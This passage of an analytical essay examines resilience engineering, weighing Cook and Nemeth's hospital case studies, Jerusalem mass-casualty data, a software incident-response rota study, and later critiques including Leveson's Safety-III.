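Cook broke most fully with the idea of returning to normal in a talk about bone, *Bone Is Resilience and Demonstrates Two Ways to Engineer Resilience* (2019), which he gave at a resilience engineering symposium in Kalmar, Sweden. He also spoke about bone that year at the Re-Deploy conference. A colleague who posted the video of that talk in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The resilience of bone and resilience engineering* (2020) thought it one of the clearest on the subject.

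In the surviving slides for a 2020 version of *The Bone Talk*, Cook (2020) insisted that bone is the archetype of resilience, not a metaphor for it. Some cells dissolve old bone while others lay down new bone along the lines of strain, so an adult's skeleton is replaced about every ten years. The cells respond to a messy network of signals, both local and from the rest of the body, without a master controller. Healing a fracture extends the same process, and the last stage can go on for years or even for life.

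Bone therefore has no fixed normal condition to return to. Cook called its resilience "Woodsian" and named graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability as its two parts. He also stressed its limits, noting that bone needs a constant supply of energy and materials, that disease or a loss of feedback can disrupt it, and that its resilience peaks and then declines with age.

Cook drew two kinds of resilience engineering from this. One works with resilience that already exists. For example, a doctor who sets a broken leg lines up the pieces and holds them still while the bone heals. People were splinting fractures about 3,500 years ago, long before anyone understood how bone heals, but they had to know what helped it heal.

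The other kind of intervention acts on the mechanisms that produce resilience. Cook's example was osteoporosis drugs that imitate the body's own signals for building bone. He quoted results for one of them, abaloparatide, in which 0.5% of patients taking it had new spinal fractures, compared with 5.6% on a placebo. This kind of intervention requires a deeper understanding of the mechanisms and creates new kinds of hazard. Cook said it was about five years old, but it seems to be older, since his slides quote a 2004 US government report that mentions new treatments of this type.

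In a hospital, keeping an operating room free is more like setting a bone, because it gives skilled staff the conditions they need. Fairbanks and colleagues suggest deliberately exposing inexperienced practitioners to disturbances, mainly near the end of their training. That is more like giving the drugs, because it tries to change how people learn to adapt. Nobody understands that process as well as biologists understand bone, so the results would be harder to predict.

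The comparison is also limited because bone grows stronger along lines of strain without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a hospital under strain gets another bed only if someone agrees to pay for it. The economic pressure in Cook and Rasmussen's model works against that decision.

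## What the two cases can and cannot show

One well-described case can prove that something is possible. The bombing case shows that a hospital can take in many casualties at once, drop most of its paperwork and return to normal within hours. The soft emergency shows that staff can fit an unplanned operation into a full day. Both cases are hard to reconcile with the view that safe work means keeping to the plan.

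The cases also give some evidence about causes, because they describe the steps people took. The anesthesiologist couldn't have chosen a room sensibly without some idea of when each would be free. The bombing is harder to interpret. The response may have gone well because senior clinicians worked in triage, because the staff had two years of practice, or because other hospitals took the worst injuries. One episode isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Neither case shows how often hospitals cope like this, since that would require a count of the times they failed.

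### Choosing cases that ended well

Cook and Nemeth call both performances "resilient" in their subtitle, so they presumably chose them partly because they went well. Choosing cases this way can make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose 100 hospitals each respond to a bombing, with these invented results:

| | Went well | Went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors at triage | 64 | 16 |
| No senior doctors at triage | 16 | 4 |

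Senior doctors were at triage in 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures, and hospitals without them did just as well. A researcher who collects only the 80 successes will miss this and may conclude that the senior doctors made the difference.

Defenders of such cases can reply that accident investigators have the reverse problem, since they choose cases that ended badly and hindsight bias then leads them to find fault. Nemeth and colleagues argue that the idea of resilience frees safety research from hindsight bias, because researchers can study how workers foresee trouble and act to avert it. This works only if the researcher records what workers expect before anyone knows the result. Son and colleagues describe researchers narrating resilient patterns "in hindsight", and knowing that events ended well can also distort the account. If a patient had received the wrong blood after the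 bombing, reviewers might well have called the missing paperwork negligence.

The reply therefore shows that studies of success are no worse than studies of failure, but it does not show that they avoid the bias. A better test would use cases chosen before their outcomes are known, such as every emergency operation added to one hospital's schedule in a month.

### Bombings in Jerusalem

Because the hospital in the bombing case is unidentified, outside records can't confirm what happened there. But two Jerusalem hospitals kept figures on many attacks, which give some idea of what such a response involves. It is unclear whether either hospital was connected with the chapter.

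One hospital is Hadassah, the city's only top-level trauma center. The other is Shaare Zedek, whose figures come from *Civilian Hospital Response to a Mass Casualty Event*, by Avidan, Hersch and colleagues.

| | Hadassah | Shaare Zedek |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2000 to September 2004 | 1983 to 2004 |
| Incidents | 33 | 31 |
| Patients | 541 | 875 |
| Average per incident | 16 | 28 |
| Needed intensive care | 101 (19%) | About 41 (4.7%) |

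Hadassah received fewer patients per incident but far more who needed intensive care, partly because ambulance crews took less severely injured people elsewhere. A casualty count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a hospital's task was. In the bombing case, readers know there were more than 50 casualties across all hospitals, but not how badly hurt they were.

Several of Hadassah's practices match the case. The first ambulance arrived about 20 minutes after an attack, and staff used that time to clear space in the emergency department. Other ambulances kept coming for about half an hour. A senior surgeon sorted patients at the door. Patients who left for scans did not return to the department, which kept room for new arrivals. Over the four years, staff moved 40 patients out of the general intensive care unit to make room for victims.

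Fairbanks and colleagues emphasize that staff mobilized themselves, whereas Hadassah's doctors considered a chain of command essential for controlling the chaos. They called in colleagues from a list, starting with those who lived nearest. Nursing students and volunteers helped under the supervision of senior nurses. Hadassah needed flexible staff, but it had planned much of that flexibility in advance.

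The victims admitted to Hadassah's intensive care unit arrived 5.5 hours after the attack on average and stayed for nine days. The attack could affect the unit for 48 hours or longer. An emergency department might be back to normal before the heaviest work in intensive care had begun, so a return to normal "within a few hours" may describe only part of a hospital.

Some harm also appears late. Hadassah's doctors found that the risk of missing an injury was high when many severely hurt people arrived together, so they had surgeons re-examine patients the next day. At Shaare Zedek, one patient died because an intestinal injury from the blast was diagnosed late. An account of the first few hours could easily describe treatment as efficient and miss a death like this.

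When the floor of a Jerusalem wedding hall collapsed in May 2001, Hadassah admitted more than 200 victims in two hours. Fairbanks and colleagues expect casualties from a building collapse to arrive slowly, because many are trapped. Hadassah's doctors concluded that a terror attack calls for the same response as any other disaster with many injured. If they are right, experience with bombings may help in more kinds of disaster than Fairbanks and colleagues suggest.

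### The emergency department in "free fall"

The free fall is a useful contrast because it went much less smoothly, and staff lost track of their patients for much of an evening. Of the 43 admitted patients already waiting for beds elsewhere, 28 filled the unit reserved for them, and the other 15 were in the acute care areas and the hallway. Patients on ventilators occupied all four critical care bays in the acute care unit. When additional critically ill people arrived, staff had to move other patients at very short notice to reach the equipment they needed.

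Staff had first used the hallway for treatment several years earlier, when there were too many patients, and this had since become part of normal operations. The department had therefore used up one of its reserves before the evening began.

Nemeth and colleagues write that the resources and strategies that normally provide resilience had run out. Fairbanks and colleagues nonetheless list the episode as an example of resilience, because staff kept working after central organization broke down and the department recovered. These readings are compatible if resilience ran out and then came back. But they make it hard to say what, short of a disaster, would count as a lack of resilience. Testing the idea therefore requires a measure of resilience that doesn't depend on how an episode ended.

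Fairbanks and colleagues admitted in 2014 that it was "not yet possible to gauge reliably" how much resilience a system had or how the amount changed over time. So nobody could say whether the hospital in the bombing case had more resilience than the department in free fall, or just an easier problem.

Son and colleagues proposed measuring how long an emergency management team takes to detect a change, decide what to do, act, and bring the event under control, and how many tasks it completes in a given time. They had not yet validated these measures, and acknowledged that real teams do not follow such steps in a neat order. Even accurate timings would describe only one performance, and a hospital that recovers from a bombing in three hours might still cope badly with an influenza outbreak that lasts for weeks.

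### Cook's later study of software engineers

Cook returned to the subject with the engineer Beth Long in *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response* (2021), a study of how one company handled failures in its online systems. Each development team had an engineer on call for its own part of the software. This arrangement broke down when several complicated incidents overlapped, and the engineers who responded were burning out.

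*On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Allspaw, Long and Cook, 2021) describes in detail a support rota that a group of experienced engineers set up. The rota began with eight people from different teams, each on call about one week in eight. Anyone in the company could summon the engineer on call, who would also join if an incident lasted too long or affected customers badly. The group met every week to review recent incidents and adjust the arrangement.

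Some incidents ended sooner, and the first responders worried less because they knew who would come to help. Other senior engineers could keep working instead of all rushing to the same emergency. Cook and Long proposed that the distinguishing feature of a resilient system is that one unit can borrow adaptive capacity, the ability to adjust when circumstances change, from another. The emergency department in the bombing case also borrowed it when clinicians came from other parts of the hospital.

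The study is more informative than the 2006 cases in one respect, because it follows an arrangement over its first year and includes what went wrong. Responders often called for help late or not at all, because they were absorbed in the problem or too confident. One member wrote a program that summoned the support engineer automatically. Members then began to leave, which increased the load on the others. If four of the eight had left, the rest would have been on call one week in four. The company responded with training, financial incentives and limits on how long people served, and it excused members from their own teams' on-call duty.

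The evidence still comes from one organization, with no comparison group. Allspaw and colleagues do not say how much faster the incidents ended, so readers can't tell how much the rota helped or whether the incidents had become easier. Cook and Allspaw also belonged to the research consortium that was working with the company. They and Long recognized that the method suits only settings where incidents are neither too rare nor too frequent, last minutes to hours, and include both minor and major ones.

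### Who has to cope with the risk?

The volunteers' growing workload illustrates an ethical objection to resilience engineering. Bergström and colleagues worry that the idea mainly serves to load the remaining risks of complex systems "onto the backs of the individual". Designers and managers create a hazardous system, and the people at the sharp end must adapt to keep it safe. If they fail, others may blame them for not being resilient enough, as earlier investigators blamed them for human error.

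In their review, a study of fishing crews shows how far resilience can differ from safety. In borderline weather the safest choice is to stop fishing, but the resilient response is to carry on and develop the skill to survive. Praising the skipper's skill can distract from the commercial pressure to fish.

Cook and Nemeth could be defended on the grounds that they define resilience as a feature of systems, but Bergström and colleagues anticipate this reply. In their review of 61 journal papers, they found that theorists usually locate resilience in the system, while researchers who study real workplaces tend to locate it in people. Of the empirical papers, 15 located it in sharp-end staff, 15 in teams or managers, and only 6 in connections between levels of the organization. The review left out book chapters, so it did not cover the 2006 chapter, but the papers it lists as locating resilience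 in sharp-end staff include a 2011 article on health care that Cook co-wrote.

The two hospital cases fit this pattern. They show an anesthesiologist negotiating for rooms and clinicians hurrying to triage, but not the managers who left slack in the schedule or decided how many people to employ. Fairbanks and colleagues also offer an uncomfortable example from the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, where operators organized the work so that older people received more radiation than younger ones. The decision was brave and arguably sensible, but Fairbanks and colleagues present it as resilience without asking who had put the operators in that position, which is the kind of account Bergström and colleagues object to.

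Their objection is weaker against Cook's wider view. In his model of going solid, he puts much of the blame on economic pressure, and Fairbanks and colleagues state that people can adapt only if the system gives them alternatives. If the anesthesiologist had failed because every room was full, an investigator who held this view would look at the schedule. The objection succeeds mainly against how the cases are told, because readers of a story about skilled people can admire them and forget what they needed from others.

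### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what resilience is. *Resilience Engineering - Theoretical and Practical Reflections on a 20-Year Journey* (Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has moved towards treating resilience as a "verb", something a system does, instead of a property it has. This view conflicts with the wording of the 2006 definition, but less with the chapter, which is mostly about what people did.

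Herrera and colleagues work in the field, which makes their criticisms harder to dismiss. They find that most research still relies on particular case studies and looks back at events, even though its researchers advocate looking ahead. They want firmer evidence that the measures proposed for managers improve frontline work. They also think the field depends too much on a few prominent researchers, including Cook, whom they call the "raconteur". The label suits Cook because he so often argued from cases, but it also suggests the weakness of that method.

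Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid uses questions about the four abilities he identified to assess an organization's potential for resilience at one point in time. But according to Herrera and colleagues, Hollnagel said that the four abilities are based on practical reasoning, not empirical data. Researchers can therefore score an organization on all four without knowing whether a high score predicts a better response to a crisis.

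*Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study of Iranian hospitals, links both individual and organizational resilience to fewer occupational accidents. These accidents happen to employees, so the study provides little evidence about patients. It also treats resilience partly as a trait of individuals, which Cook and Nemeth's definition doesn't cover, so two researchers can both report measuring resilience and mean quite different things.

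*From cognitive overload to institutional escalation* (2026) proposes a model in which the demands on clinicians can exceed their mental capacity while they are still compensating. Patients might get good care all afternoon from staff who are close to their limit, and a measure based on results would not detect the danger.

The sharpest recent criticism comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who co-edited the 2006 book. In *Safety-III* (2026), she attacks Safety-II, Hollnagel's later approach, which defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. She finds this definition hopelessly vague, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings. She also calls trying to learn from success "folly", because people who get away with something risky become more confident that it is safe.

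In one of her examples, a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had left it out in similar cases without harm, but this type of operation was new and required it. Nobody had told the nurse this, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving the drug. The staff had drawn the wrong lesson from past success, and investigators found the communication gaps only after the third such incident.

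This also applies to the bombing case, since staff who drop the paperwork in several attacks without visible harm may come to think this is safe. But Leveson goes too far when she argues that investigators already know why things usually go right. Few people outside the operating room would know how the anesthesiologist found space for the soft emergency, and a manager who didn't know might well remove the slack that made it possible. The two cases are also more informative than uneventful days because something tested the system in both.

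Leveson is closer to Cook on responsibility. She argues that frontline workers cannot be held responsible for making systems resilient, and that people can correct problems only if the system's design gives them the flexibility to do so. Fairbanks and colleagues say much the same about alternatives. Leveson and Cook still differ, largely on method. Leveson wants specialists to identify hazards and design them out in advance, while Cook put more weight on studying how practitioners already cope.

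Evidence that such study improves care is still scarce. *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, a 2025 study in an emergency department, notes that few Safety-II studies have led to interventions that improve the quality of care. The study combined direct observation with repeated rounds of changes that staff helped to design.
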